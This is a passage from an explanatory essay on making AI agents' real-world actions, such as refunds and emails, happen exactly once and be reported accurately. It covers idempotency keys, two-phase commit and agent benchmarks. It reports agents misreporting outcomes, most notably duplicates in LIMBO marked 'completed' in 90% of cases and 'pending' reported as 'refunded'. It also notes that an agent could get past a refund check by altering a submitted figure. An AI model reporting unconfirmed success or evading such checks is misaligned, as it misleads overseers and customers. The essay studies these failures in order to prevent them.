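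Saltzer and colleagues' main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. The disk at either end may corrupt the data, the software may copy it wrongly, the network may drop or duplicate part of it, or one of the computers may crash halfway through. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the network errors, so they have B read the finished copy back from its own disk, compute a checksum (a short number calculated from the contents) and send it to A. A treats the transfer as complete only if this matches the checksum of the original, which catches an error wherever it occurred.

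They also describe a network at M.I.T. that verified a checksum each time data travelled between two gateways, the machines that connected local networks. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. The owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old printouts.

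Acknowledgments of delivery have the same limitation. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned one for every message it delivered. These helped to control congestion, but Saltzer and colleagues report that they were never very helpful to applications, because they didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the application on that computer can report whether it did.

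Alternatively, the receiving computer can take responsibility for the action when it accepts the message, much as a mail server does when it replies "250 OK". Saltzer and colleagues describe two situations in which this may not be enough. The first is when the receiving application may fail or refuse to act. The second is when one action should happen only if another succeeds, which requires two-phase commit. The shop's task involves both, because the payment service may refuse the refund, and the customer should get a confirmation only if the refund goes through.

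The argument does not specify where the ends are, and Saltzer and colleagues say that finding them takes care. If the shop only needs proof that it sent a notice, the end is the customer's mail server. But if the customer has to know about the refund, the end is the customer, and only the customer's own reply can confirm it. Some goals have no endpoint that can check them.

### From "queued" to "sent"

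An agent that receives "queued" and writes "sent" claims an acknowledgment it never got. The end-to-end argument implies that the provider's reply can't substitute for one from the customer's server. The agent also can't assume that the missing reply is on its way, because the harness can't distinguish a lost reply from one that was never sent, as in the Two Generals problem. An agent should therefore report no more than the strongest acknowledgment it has received.

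People say "I've emailed her" after pressing send, with no more evidence than the agent has that the email arrived. For a routine email, the difference between sending and arriving rarely matters. It matters more for the refund, where the same habit leads an agent to report "pending" as "refunded", and a customer who believes the money has arrived may stop asking for it.

Acknowledgments can be ranked only within a single action, so a "250 OK" for the email is no evidence about the refund. A later failure also overrides an earlier success. If the email bounces after the server accepted it, the harness should correct the report, which is easier if the original report included the time of the acknowledgment. The harness also needs a way to check that the reply came from the service, such as a signature.

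A system that is verifiable by construction can enforce the rule with a fixed list that maps each status to a sentence. In the refund example, the staff would then read: "The payment service has accepted a $40 refund, which is still pending. The mail provider has accepted the confirmation email." The email's statement about the refund should also come from a fixed list, because the email is a report too. If the model wrote "we have refunded your $40" while the refund was pending, the customer would receive a false report even though the staff saw an accurate one.

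## Retrying after a timeout: idempotency keys and read-backs

Suppose the shop's harness sends the 40-dollar refund request and gets no reply within 30 seconds. As in the Two Generals problem, the harness can't distinguish a lost request from a lost reply. The payment service may also still be processing the refund. The customer may get nothing if the harness doesn't retry, or 80 dollars if it sends the request again.

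A request is safe to repeat if it is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. A full refund usually is. *About Preventing Unintended Refunds*, a guide from the website builder Wix, explains that Wix's server rejects a second full refund because refunds can't exceed the original charge, but processes both of two identical partial refunds. If the faulty product was a 40-dollar item in a 120-dollar order, the server would accept a second 40-dollar refund because the total refunded would still be less than the original charge.

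### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key lets the service recognize a repeated request. Many payment companies accept one, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, is working on a common format. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, set out the current draft. With the payment company Stripe, as described in Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a refund would go like this:

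1. The harness generates a long random identifier and sends it in a header with the refund request. Stripe hasn't seen the key before, so it processes the request normally.
2. Once execution has begun, Stripe saves the status code and body of its reply under that key. If the request fails validation before that point, Stripe saves nothing, and the harness can correct the request and send it again.
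3. If the harness repeats the request with the same key, Stripe returns the saved reply and doesn't pay again. If the first request is still running, the harness gets a conflict error (code 409) and should wait before trying the same key again.
4. If the same key arrives with a different amount, Stripe returns an error. The IETF draft recommends code 422 for this.
5. Stripe may delete the key after 24 hours. A request that reuses a deleted key counts as new, so it can pay a second time.

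A retry with a key can therefore recover the missing acknowledgment. The shop, which had no evidence about the refund before the retry, then gets the reply it should have received the first time.

However, that reply may be out of date. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes services that return the original response even if the system's state has since changed. A refund that was "pending" at first would still come back as "pending" after the customer had been paid, so the harness must query the current status separately.

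In version 1 of its interface, Stripe also saves replies with code 500, which signals a server fault, so the harness gets the same 500 each time it repeats the request, even if the refund exists. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the outcome of such a request as indeterminate, because it may have had side effects. The harness has to look up the refund or wait for one of the signed notices that Stripe sends about events.

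Stripe's *API v2 overview* describes a newer version of the API that retries failed work and returns an updated reply. The IETF draft has moved toward a similar approach. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) recommended returning the earlier result, whether success or error. The October 2026 draft recommends a response "consistent with the request being completed according to the user's intent", and notes that this wording is still open for discussion.

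Services also keep keys for different periods. Stripe's newer version recognizes a repeat for 30 days, Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes, and Nuvei keeps keys for only 15 minutes. At PayPal the period depends on the interface, and some interfaces don't accept a key at all. A harness that crashes and resumes an hour later could retry safely with one company but pay twice with another. If Stripe's 24-hour window passes without an answer, Stripe tells developers to find out what happened before retrying with either the old key or a new one.

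With Wix, the harness can instead state in its request how much of the charge has already been refunded, and the server rejects the request if the figure is wrong. If the harness sends the 40-dollar refund twice, each time giving the earlier total as zero, the second copy fails. The server counts only completed refunds, but it also refuses a new refund while another is pending. An agent could still defeat the check by treating the error as a wrong figure to correct, changing it to 40 and resending the request.

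Wix says developers can skip this check if they look up the refunded total immediately before each refund. But that look-up is a read-back, and it won't show a refund request that is still on its way.

### Requests still in flight

The most thorough study of this problem is *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* by Jiapeng Li of Microsoft (2026). It introduces LIMBO, a simulated workplace in which agents charge customers, send email, publish posts, open tickets, edit a database and deploy software. The simulator makes one of these actions fail in a controlled way, and a program then compares the agent's work with a ledger of every effect that took place. Li ran 25,930 episodes, each one attempt at a task, with nine models.

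LIMBO has twelve kinds of fault. In four of them the service plainly refuses the request, for instance because the agent has sent too many, and agents almost never caused duplicates. In the other eight, the reply is ambiguous or misleading:

| What the agent sees | What happened | How to avoid a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The service never executed the request | Read back, then resend |
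| Timeout | The service executed it, but the reply got lost | Read back, then leave it |
| Timeout | The request takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Resend with the same key, or wait and ask a person |
| Timeout | The request takes effect after 40 seconds to 2 hours | Resend with the same key |
| Error 500 | The service never executed the request | Read back, then resend |
| Error 500 | The service executed it | Read back, then leave it |
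| Timeout on a batch | The service executed the first half | Read back, then send only the rest |
| Success | The service received and executed the request twice | Send a key with the first attempt |

A *late commit* is a request that takes effect after the client has timed out. *Redelivery*, the fault in the last row, happens when the network delivers one request twice. The agent receives an ordinary success response, which gives no sign of the duplicate.

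Reading back before retrying works if the refund is visible by the time the agent looks. Li proves that it can't always work for late commits. Suppose a refund request without an idempotency key times out at $t_0$, and consider two possible worlds. In world $A$, the service never executes the request. In world $L_\delta$, it executes the request at $t_0 + \delta$. New records may take a further time $\lambda$ to appear in a read-back.

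Now take any policy that acts only on what it observes and always completes the refund in world $A$ within a time $T$ of the timeout. Li's first proposition is that this policy pays twice in world $L_\delta$ whenever

$$\delta > T + \lambda.$$

The proof compares the policy's behavior in both worlds. In world $A$, the only way to complete the refund is to send it again, so the policy resends it at some time $t_r \le t_0 + T$. In world $L_\delta$, the original request hasn't taken effect by $t_r$, so every read-back until then returns the same answer as in world $A$. Since the policy has seen the same things in both worlds, it resends the refund in world $L_\delta$ too. The original request then also goes through, and the customer gets 80 dollars.

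Better reasoning doesn't help, because the agent has the same evidence in both worlds when it decides. It can avoid the duplicate by asking a person instead of resending, but then it no longer completes the task by itself in world $A$. The other option requires a known limit $\Delta$ on how long a request can stay in flight. The agent can then wait until $t_0 + \Delta + \lambda$, read back, and resend only if the refund is missing.

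Li's second proposition is that stable keys are sufficient to make the refund happen exactly once. Suppose the service executes the request for each key at most once and returns the original outcome for repeats (and, for an interrupted batch, resumes where it stopped). The client keeps sending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgment, so at least one copy takes effect. Every copy carries that key, including a late original or a redelivered copy, so no more than one can take effect.

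Real services don't quite meet these assumptions. Once a key expires, a retry can carry out the request again. A service may also store an error 500 and return it on every retry, but that error is not an acknowledgment. The key also has to be on the first attempt, because a key added only to the retry can't identify an original sent without one.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, turn this reasoning into a rule for when a retry $a$ is justified. Let $W$ be the set of worlds consistent with what the agent has seen and with what the service guarantees:

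$$\text{Justified}(a) \iff \text{Protected}(a)\ \lor\ \forall w \in W:\ \text{Ended}(w) \land \text{NoEffect}(w).$$

A retry is protected against duplication if it reuses a valid idempotency key for the same operation. Without one, the agent must know that the original request has not taken effect and will not do so later. An empty read-back doesn't establish this if the read may be stale or the request may still be in flight. A retry can therefore be a mistake even if it causes no duplicate.

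### How often agents repeat an action

In the main experiment, Li gave the models no special help, but each task did end with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. These are the shares of episodes with a duplicate:

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, reply lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Error 500, request executed | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit (90 seconds) | 56% | 70–71% |
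| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The weaker ones were GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Li left a ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the pooled figures because it didn't complete all its runs.

After a timeout, the frontier models usually read back the state to check whether the request had gone through before acting again, which is why they almost never repeated an action whose reply got lost. They also completed the task in 99% of episodes where the service had never executed the request, so they weren't avoiding duplicates simply by not retrying.

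The same habit led to duplicates when commits were late. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, found nothing, and published again. The original post then appeared 90 seconds after the first attempt. Given the same task and fault, Astra asked the simulated on-call operator for help, and the announcement appeared once. Astra had the lowest rate of duplicates under late commits, at 25%, although with so few distinct tasks the plausible range is 13% to 42%.

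All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were working with records that update slowly, and they waited for the documented delay, counting from the error. In LIMBO, a sent email can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. If the email goes out 90 seconds late, it may not appear until three and a half minutes after the first attempt. An agent that searches after two minutes finds nothing and sends the email again.

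A read-back that misses recent changes may be worse than none. When frontier models could not check whether an action had taken effect, they asked the operator in 87% of the relevant episodes, and duplicates occurred in 13%. When they could check, they mostly trusted what they found, and duplicates occurred in 28% of episodes with up-to-date records and 31% with records that were slow to update. The comparison overstates the benefit of asking for help, because the simulated operator can see the true outcome and answers truthfully, while a shop employee who looked at the same stale list would make the same mistake as the model.

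Models have almost no control over redelivery, and eight of the nine had a duplicate rate of 74% or 75%. That figure mostly reflects how many actions in the benchmark accept a key. Of the eleven kinds of write in LIMBO that are unsafe to repeat, only two accept a key. Among frontier models, actions that accepted a key led to duplicates in 1.5% of the episodes with late or misreported effects. In the shop's task, the confirmation email may therefore be at greater risk of duplication than the refund, since payment services commonly accept keys and LIMBO's mail tool, for example, does not.

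Li also measured how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from the model and how much from the *tool contract* (what the tool's interface offers, such as keys and up-to-date reads). For faults that an immediate read-back can resolve, the model accounted for 53%. For late commits and redelivery, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. The harness hardly mattered in either case.

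The duplicate rates would probably be higher in ordinary use, since few people tell an agent to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a read-back can resolve and from 58% to 71% for late commits. Most of the increase in the first group came from the weaker models. But LIMBO injects a fault into almost every episode, so these figures are not estimates of how often a shop would pay a refund twice.

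The agents' reports rarely mentioned the duplicates. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained at least one duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported its final status as "completed". In 80% it also left the field for actions with uncertain outcomes empty. These are false successes, but the agent is less to blame after redelivery, when its record shows only a normal success. After a late commit, the record shows a timeout followed by a second attempt, which should have been reason enough to report some doubt.

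### Adding keys, waiting and guards

To test the effect of keys directly, Li changed the simulated services so that every write that was unsafe to repeat accepted an idempotency key. The only other change was to the tool descriptions, which now explained the keys. In tests with four models, duplicates fell from 61% to 9% under late commits and from 74% to 7% under redelivery. The agents attached a key in 98% of the episodes with faults, without being told to.

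The remaining duplicates came from mishandled keys. None of the 432 late-commit retries that reused the original key led to a duplicate. In another 56, the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of these retries led to a duplicate. In the last two, the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both led to a duplicate because the service treats a request with a new key as a different operation.

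Waiting is the main alternative for services that don't accept keys. Li tested a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and the tools, that held back each repeated request for a fixed time and then checked whether the original had taken effect. With late commits that always arrived after 90 seconds, a two-minute wait worked in 99% of episodes. That was better than keys as the agents used them. But few services document a limit on how long a request can stay in flight, so Li also drew delays at random between 40 seconds and 2 hours:

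| Policy | Exactly-once success | Average simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| No wrapper, few keys | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then read back | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes, then read back | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then read back | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, with a guard | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

The exact percentages depend on the delays Li chose. The general result doesn't, because any fixed wait will miss a request that takes longer.

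The *guard* in the last row is a more elaborate wrapper. It attaches keys where the service accepts them, reads back before a repeated request, and checks again once slow records have had time to update. It also blocks repeats it cannot verify and reports unknown outcomes to the model. With the original services, the guard raised exactly-once success across all faults from 59% to 76% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the weakest of the four models.

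The guard raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate under late commits from 50% to 71%. The guard's message said that it would verify before any identical retry, and Sol seems to have relied on this. Asking the operator for help was a cautious strategy that worked, but Sol did so in only 3% of episodes with the guard, down from 12%. It checked and retried in 88%, up from 59%. Like Sol's own check, the guard's check was a read-back, so it couldn't detect a request that was still in flight.

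Li's explanation fits these numbers well, but the study doesn't isolate the message as the cause. Li tested the guard without the message only on the two models that the guard helped most. Even so, a guard should attach keys silently, or report that the outcome is unknown without suggesting that it will find out, because either change is easy to make.

Automatic retries without keys did far more damage. Many software libraries resend a request after a timeout without notifying the calling program. When Li added this behaviour, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, because the library had repeated the action before the model received anything. Stripe's libraries can also retry automatically, but they can generate a key and reuse it for each attempt.

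No wrapper can fully make up for a missing key. Li tried one that had complete information about every request in flight, and it still reached only 87% with the original services. Nearly all of its failures were redeliveries of requests that couldn't carry a key. Li therefore recommends changes to the Model Context Protocol, including a standard key argument for tools that are unsafe to repeat and a declared way to check the status of every write. A server can currently mark a tool as idempotent, but only as a hint.

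### Who should choose the key

If an altered key defeats the protection, it matters whether the model or the harness manages the key. Liu and colleagues tested how reliably models pick the right key when shown two. In the prompt, they told the model that a request had timed out and that a read-back, which might be stale, had found nothing. They also gave it the original key and explained that repeating the request with that key was safe. Some versions of the prompt had one extra line with a second key, which was not valid for this request.

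The wording of that line strongly affected GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models tested. Without a second key, Luna retried with the correct key in all 40 decisions. It did so in 39 of 40 when the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30 decisions, Luna used the wrong key 11 times, which could have caused a duplicate, and left the matter unresolved 19 times.

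Other phrasings gave similar results. Luna used the correct key in 27 of 120 decisions when the line described a "possible", "potential" or "proposed" recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when it described another key string in neutral terms. An explicit disclaimer that the key was unrelated and "not a recommendation" didn't reliably help. Luna chose correctly in only 22 of 40 of those decisions, mostly because it often didn't retry at all.

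GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time, so not all models have this weakness. Liu and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning and used only four software tasks. But a real conversation could easily contain a key from another refund, and there is little reason to let the model choose when the harness can store the key and attach it to every attempt.

The harness then has to decide which requests are attempts at the same action. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose calculating the key from the request itself:

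$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{action},\ \text{payload},\ \text{time bucket}).$$

A hash function turns its inputs into a short code, and the same inputs always give the same code. The payload here is the order number and the amount. The time bucket is a fixed-length period that distinguishes a request made today from an identical one made next week. Mansoor and colleagues don't give a length, so suppose each bucket lasts five minutes, starting at 10:00, 10:05 and so on.

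The agent sends the 40-dollar refund at 10:04:50. The payment service executes it, but the reply gets lost. At 10:05:20 the model calls the refund tool again. The agent, action and payload are unchanged, but the time bucket has changed, so the hash produces a new key. The service treats the call as a new request and pays another 40 dollars.

The opposite mistake is to give two different refunds the same key. Suppose the order contained two faulty items at 40 dollars each, and the shop wants to refund them separately. The agent sends one refund at 10:01 and the other at 10:03. All four inputs match, so both requests have the same key. The service pays once and answers the second request with the saved reply from the first. The agent sees two successful replies and reports two refunds, but the customer is 40 dollars short.

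Changing the length of the bucket only trades one mistake for the other. If the first attempt is equally likely to fall anywhere in a bucket of length $B$, a retry after a delay $d$ lands in a different bucket with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{d}{B}\right).$$

With a 30-second delay and five-minute buckets, the chance that a retry falls in a different bucket from the original request is 10%. With 24-hour buckets it is about 0.03%, but the service would then ignore any second 40-dollar refund that the same agent made on that order on the same day.

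Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper calculates the key once and reuses it for its own retries, so those retries wouldn't pay twice in this way. A double payment can happen when the model makes a new tool call, or when the harness restarts and calculates the key again. Two intended refunds can be merged into one whether or not either of these happens.

Their experiments test a different part of the design, checking before retrying. In simulations with many faults, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on another. These large reductions are relative to an agent whose instructions told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys, and each figure comes from only 25 runs with one small model. In a separate test, checking without ever retrying did slightly better than checking and then retrying, with duplicates in about 20% of runs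 compared with 28%.

A better key identifies the intended action and doesn't depend on when the request is sent. Stripe suggests either a random key, which the program saves and sends with every attempt, or one derived from an existing object such as a shopping cart. The shop could give each approved refund its own number when staff request it, and use that number as the key. Refunds for two faulty items would then have different keys, while a retry would have the same key as the original request, even the next morning. The harness can also look for the header that Stripe adds to replayed replies. If that header appears on the reply to what should have been a first attempt, two different actions probably share a key.

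### The wrong refund, paid once

With a stable key and a final status from the payment service, the shop can be fairly confident that this refund happened and that retries didn't pay it twice. But this doesn't verify the outcome claim. If the agent picked the wrong one of two orders, the key only prevents the service from refunding that order more than once. The service won't catch the error when it compares parameters, because it only checks that a retry matches the first attempt, and both name the same wrong order.

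If the agent then notices the mistake and refunds the correct order, that is a new action and should get a new key. The shop has now paid 80 dollars through two valid refunds, and getting the first 40 back requires a separate action. Li could detect such mistakes because each simulated refund task specified which charge to refund and which to leave alone. A real payment service has no such specification to check against.

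## Two-phase commit and what it asks of each service

An idempotency key protects one action at a time, but the shop's customer should get both the refund and the email confirming it, or neither. If the payment service refuses the refund after the email has gone out, the customer has a false confirmation, even if the harness handled each request correctly.

Databases spread over several computers have the same problem. For example, a transfer between two bank branches must change both ledgers or neither. The standard solution is two-phase commit, in which a coordinator collects promises from all the participants before it tells any of them to commit. Jim Gray described it in lecture notes from 1978.

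### The protocol, message by message

In *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System* (1986), Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck set out what each party writes to its log and when. They found earlier descriptions vague on this point. The log is a file on storage that survives a crash. To *force* a record is to wait until it reaches that storage before doing anything else.

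Suppose the payment service and the mail service both supported the protocol. A successful run would go like this:

1. The coordinator sends both services a "prepare" message.
2. The payment service checks that it can pay the refund, sets the 40 dollars aside, forces a "prepare" record to its log, and only then votes yes. The mail service does the same with the email.
3. When both votes have arrived, the coordinator forces a "commit" record to its own log. This is the *commit point*, after which no crash can reverse the decision.
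4. The coordinator sends both services a "commit" message.
5. Each service forces its own "commit" record, sends an acknowledgment, and completes its part.
6. When the coordinator has both acknowledgments, it writes an "end" record, which it needn't force, and can forget the transaction.

A service that can't do its part force-writes an "abort" record and votes no. It can drop the work immediately, since a single no vote aborts the whole transaction. The coordinator also aborts if it detects that a service failed before voting. With two services, a successful run takes eight messages and five forced writes.

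A service must write its "prepare" record before it votes yes. If the payment service voted first and crashed before writing the record, it would find no trace of the vote after restarting and would cancel the refund. By then, the coordinator might already have counted the vote and told the mail service to send the email. For the same reason, the coordinator must log its decision before sending it.

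An acknowledgment in this protocol also guarantees more than a mail provider's "queued". A service acknowledges a decision only after recording it, so it never needs to ask about that decision again. If the coordinator restarts and finds a "commit" record without an "end" record, it resends the decision until every service acknowledges it. A service that restarts after voting yes keeps asking the coordinator for the outcome.

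Two-phase commit is consistent with the Two Generals result, which rules out agreement after a fixed number of messages. The protocol sets no such limit, so a service that has voted yes may have to wait indefinitely.

### When the coordinator crashes

That wait is the protocol's main weakness. Suppose both services have voted yes, but the coordinator crashes before the payment service receives the decision. The payment service can't cancel the refund, because the coordinator may have written its "commit" record and told the staff that the refund went through. It also can't issue the refund, because the coordinator may have decided to abort. Querying the mail service helps only if the decision reached that service before the crash. Otherwise the 40 dollars stay set aside until the coordinator recovers.

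Skeen (1981), in *Nonblocking Commit Protocols*, worked out exactly when a protocol can get stuck like this. For each state $s$ that a participant can be in, let the *concurrency set* $C(s)$ contain every state that another participant could be in at the same time. Call $s$ *committable* if being in it implies that everyone has voted yes. A protocol never blocks working participants if and only if every state $s$ meets two conditions:

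- $C(s)$ does not contain both a commit state and an abort state.
- If $s$ is not committable, $C(s)$ contains no commit state.

In two-phase commit, a service that has voted yes is in a waiting state $w$. Each of the other services may have not yet voted, be waiting too, or have aborted or committed, so $C(w)$ contains every state in the protocol. The waiting service doesn't know how the others voted, so $w$ is not committable. Therefore $w$ violates both conditions.

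Skeen's remedy is to add a state between waiting and committing. The coordinator first tells the participants that everyone voted yes, and tells them to commit only after they have received that message. But Skeen assumes that the network never fails and reliably reports which computers have crashed. A harness that reaches a payment service over the internet can't rely on either assumption.

Gray and Lamport's Paxos Commit protocol (*Consensus on Transaction Commit*, 2004) replaces the single coordinator with $2F+1$ coordinators and makes progress as long as $F+1$ of them are working, so three coordinators can tolerate the loss of one. Two-phase commit is the special case $F = 0$. Gray and Lamport criticize earlier designs that simply appoint a new coordinator when the old one fails, because participants may then get instructions from two processes that both claim the role.

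Even Paxos Commit is guaranteed to finish only when enough of the network works properly for long enough, though it always keeps participants consistent. Gray and Lamport cite a theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, which implies that if messages can take any amount of time, no deterministic protocol can keep all participants consistent and also guarantee progress after a single failure.

Mohan and colleagues disagreed and argued that complicated protocols for rare failures aren't worth the overhead they add to normal operation. That seems right for the shop, where a refund that waits ten minutes for a server to restart does little harm if the screen doesn't show it as completed in the meantime. Blocking is more serious in a busy database, where a waiting transaction keeps its locks and can hold up every other transaction that needs the same records.

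### What each service must be able to do

Two-phase commit makes three demands on a participant:

- **Prepare:** it must do everything that could fail, in a form that it can still undo.
- **Hold:** it must keep its promise through crashes for as long as the decision takes, and may not cancel on its own.
- **Obey:** it must commit or abort when told to, even after a restart.

Ordinary services vary in how well they meet these demands:

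| Service | Prepare | Hold | Obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with two-phase commit | Yes | Yes, though long waits cause problems | Yes |
| Hotel hold that expires at 6 p.m. | Yes | Only until 6 p.m. | Only until 6 p.m. |
| Email draft | Partly: it saves the text but doesn't establish that sending will work | Yes, unless someone deletes it | Deleting works, but sending may fail |
| Plain email API | No: one request sends the message | No | No: nothing can recall the message |

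PostgreSQL's *PREPARE TRANSACTION* describes a command in the open-source database that stores a transaction's full state on disk. The database can then very probably commit the transaction even if it crashes first. Any session can commit the prepared transaction or roll it back, so a coordinator that restarts can still complete it. This would also let an administrator manually roll back one participant's part while the other participants commit theirs.

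PostgreSQL's *Two-Phase Transactions* says a transaction should normally stay in the prepared state only very briefly, though outages elsewhere can prolong it. PostgreSQL's developers advise against leaving transactions prepared for long, partly because this interferes with reclaiming storage.

The hotel hold fails in a less obvious way. If the coordinator decides to commit at 5:59 and its message arrives at 6:01, the flight in the same booking may go ahead without the room. An expiry time makes sense for the hotel, which doesn't want to keep a room empty because someone else's server crashed, but it lets the hotel abort after voting yes.

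In the shop's task, neither service meets the requirements of two-phase commit if the refund and the email are each a single request that takes effect when the service processes it. Card payments can come closer, because a shop can authorize an amount first and capture it later. The harness can hold the email back until the refund succeeds, as some agent runtimes do. This prevents the email from confirming a refund that failed, but the email can still fail after the customer has been refunded.

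### Who coordinates, and what "completed" means

The coordinator should be ordinary code rather than a model that uses tool calls to ask each service to prepare, read the votes and send the decision. Its job is to apply a fixed rule and keep a log. It must commit only if every vote is yes, but models sometimes ignore what a tool returned, as Soni found in *ToolFailBench*. After a crash it must repeat its earlier decision, but a restarted model might decide differently, especially if the harness had shortened the history and dropped the votes. And if the model wrote the commit record, that record would be no better evidence than the report it was meant to support.

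The coordinator should therefore be an ordinary program with a log that the model can't edit. The model can still propose which actions belong together and send the program a request to commit them.

"Completed" can then mean exactly that the coordinator's log contains a commit record for this transaction. In Mohan and colleagues' protocol, no one may tell the user that the transaction has committed until that record is in the log. The services haven't received the decision at that point, so the effects come slightly later. The record establishes that the refund and the email will both go ahead, provided the services keep their promises. A shop that wants confirmation from the services can wait for the "end" record. If the coordinator can't be reached, the screen should show the outcome as unknown.

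*AstronOS* (Nie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long tasks, developed at the Chinese company iFLYTEK, that follows a similar rule. The system first treats whatever a model, person or tool returns as a "candidate result". Later steps may rely on that result only after the system has checked it against the current record of the task and saved it as a new version. Saving fails if the record has changed since the check, or if an earlier attempt at the same step has already succeeded.

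But Nie and colleagues limit this guarantee to the system's own record, so it doesn't cover external actions by tools. If AstronOS accepted the result "refund paid", its commit record would show that the result passed the checks even if the customer never got the money.

### A permit for one route

Zhu and Wang (2026) adapt prepare and commit more directly to agents in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*. They start from the fact that an agent can often reach the same service in several ways, such as a web page, a command line or an API. A shop might restrict the refund button on its payment dashboard but forget that a script can issue refunds too.

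In their protocol, the operator first registers every route by which an agent can cause an effect, and a program verifies that each one passes through a checkpoint. A refund then takes two steps:

1. **Prepare.** The checkpoint translates the request into a standard description of its effect, including the operation, the recipient and the amount. It compares this with the agent's permissions and earlier actions, reads the current state of the order, and issues a single-use ticket. The ticket is valid only for this effect, route and state.
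2. **Commit.** The checkpoint translates the request again and repeats the checks. If everything still matches, the service uses up the ticket and performs the refund in one indivisible step, and returns a receipt.

If the agent prepares the refund on the dashboard and presents the ticket through the API, the checkpoint cancels the ticket. The agent has to prepare the refund again because the API may have different defaults, such as refunding the whole order when the request doesn't include an amount. The old and new tickets have the same idempotency key, which comes from the task and request numbers, so at most one of them can lead to a refund.

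The protocol reports one of three outcomes:

$$
\text{outcome} =
\begin{cases}
\text{Commit} & \text{if the checks passed and a valid receipt arrived,}\\
\text{Deny} & \text{if a check failed before the service acted,}\\
\text{Indeterminate} & \text{if the service may have acted but no valid receipt arrived.}
\end{cases}
$$

The third outcome is the most useful addition. The five task statuses in the Model Context Protocol have no equivalent, so a harness has to record an unknown result as "failed" or "working". After an indeterminate outcome, the caller must look up the original request and may not assume it failed and submit a new one. Zhu and Wang state that "an agent-supplied success string is not an authoritative receipt".

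Every reported commit provably corresponds to one verified receipt and at most one effect per ticket. The proof assumes that the service can check the state, use up the ticket and act in a single step, and that it keeps a durable receipt even if the reply is lost. The broader guarantee, that no unauthorized effect gets through, also requires a complete list of routes. A shop can check its own list of routes, but it can't add the single-step commit to another company's payment service.

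Zhu and Wang tested the design on 1,732 scripted scenarios, each run through two versions of the software, and every run ended as intended. One shared policy applied to every route, without tickets, handled only 1,440 correctly. It missed 96 switches of route, 96 changes of state between prepare and commit, and 100 harmful combinations of permitted actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending it to an outsider. The scenarios ran on simulated services without a live agent, and they cover the problems the protocol was built to catch. The results show that the software matches the design, but they don't measure how often the problems arise.

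This has two steps but isn't two-phase commit in the full sense. The ticket is a permit from the checkpoint, not a promise by the payment service. It covers only one effect, so it doesn't tie the refund to the email.

### Inputs that change before the commit

An agent may read an order, think for a minute, and then request a refund that is no longer justified, perhaps because a colleague has since refunded the customer by phone. A database can process that request without error, since its guarantees don't cover what the agent read earlier or elsewhere. The design in *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) therefore rechecks the data, evidence, policy and authority behind an action at the moment of commit, and holds them fixed until the change is durable.

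*Cognitive Serializability*, the stricter of two guarantees, requires everything the agent was shown to still be true at a single point in time. The weaker one, *Effect-Compatible Cognitive Admission*, allows the inputs to change as long as a registered rule accepts the action given all the current values together.

A program has to check the current values together, because a refund may be allowed after either of two changes but not after both. Suppose a shop has refunded 100 dollars today and has a daily limit of 200 when the agent proposes a 40-dollar refund. If only the day's total rises, to 150, the refund still fits, because the new total would be 190. If only the limit falls, to 150, the refund also fits, because the new total would be 140. If both change, the new total would be 190, which exceeds the limit of 150. A program that checked each change against the old value of the other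 would wrongly approve the refund.

A value can also change between the check and the commit, so each one needs something to hold it still. He and Yu accept four methods:

- The value is in the same database as the change, and the same locks protect both.
- The source of the value signs a reservation, promising to keep it unchanged until the commit.
- The source takes part in an atomic commit protocol such as two-phase commit.
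- The source guarantees the value for a fixed period, and the system can prove that the commit will finish within it.

If no method is available, the system rejects the action. An ordinary expiry date doesn't qualify for the last method, because nothing ensures that the commit will finish in time.

The second method brings back the blocking problem. If a commit's outcome is unknown, the source must not release its reservation after a timeout, because the change may have gone through. It must wait for proof that the transaction can no longer commit. He and Yu accept that a reservation may remain forever, and treat this as a loss of availability, not of safety.

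The design is also meant to prevent false reports, such as when an agent records "order placed" in its memory before the database has confirmed the order. If the transaction then aborts, the agent goes on to act and report as if the order had been placed. To prevent this, the database saves a receipt in the same transaction as the change, so neither can exist without the other, and the agent's memory changes only once there is a receipt.

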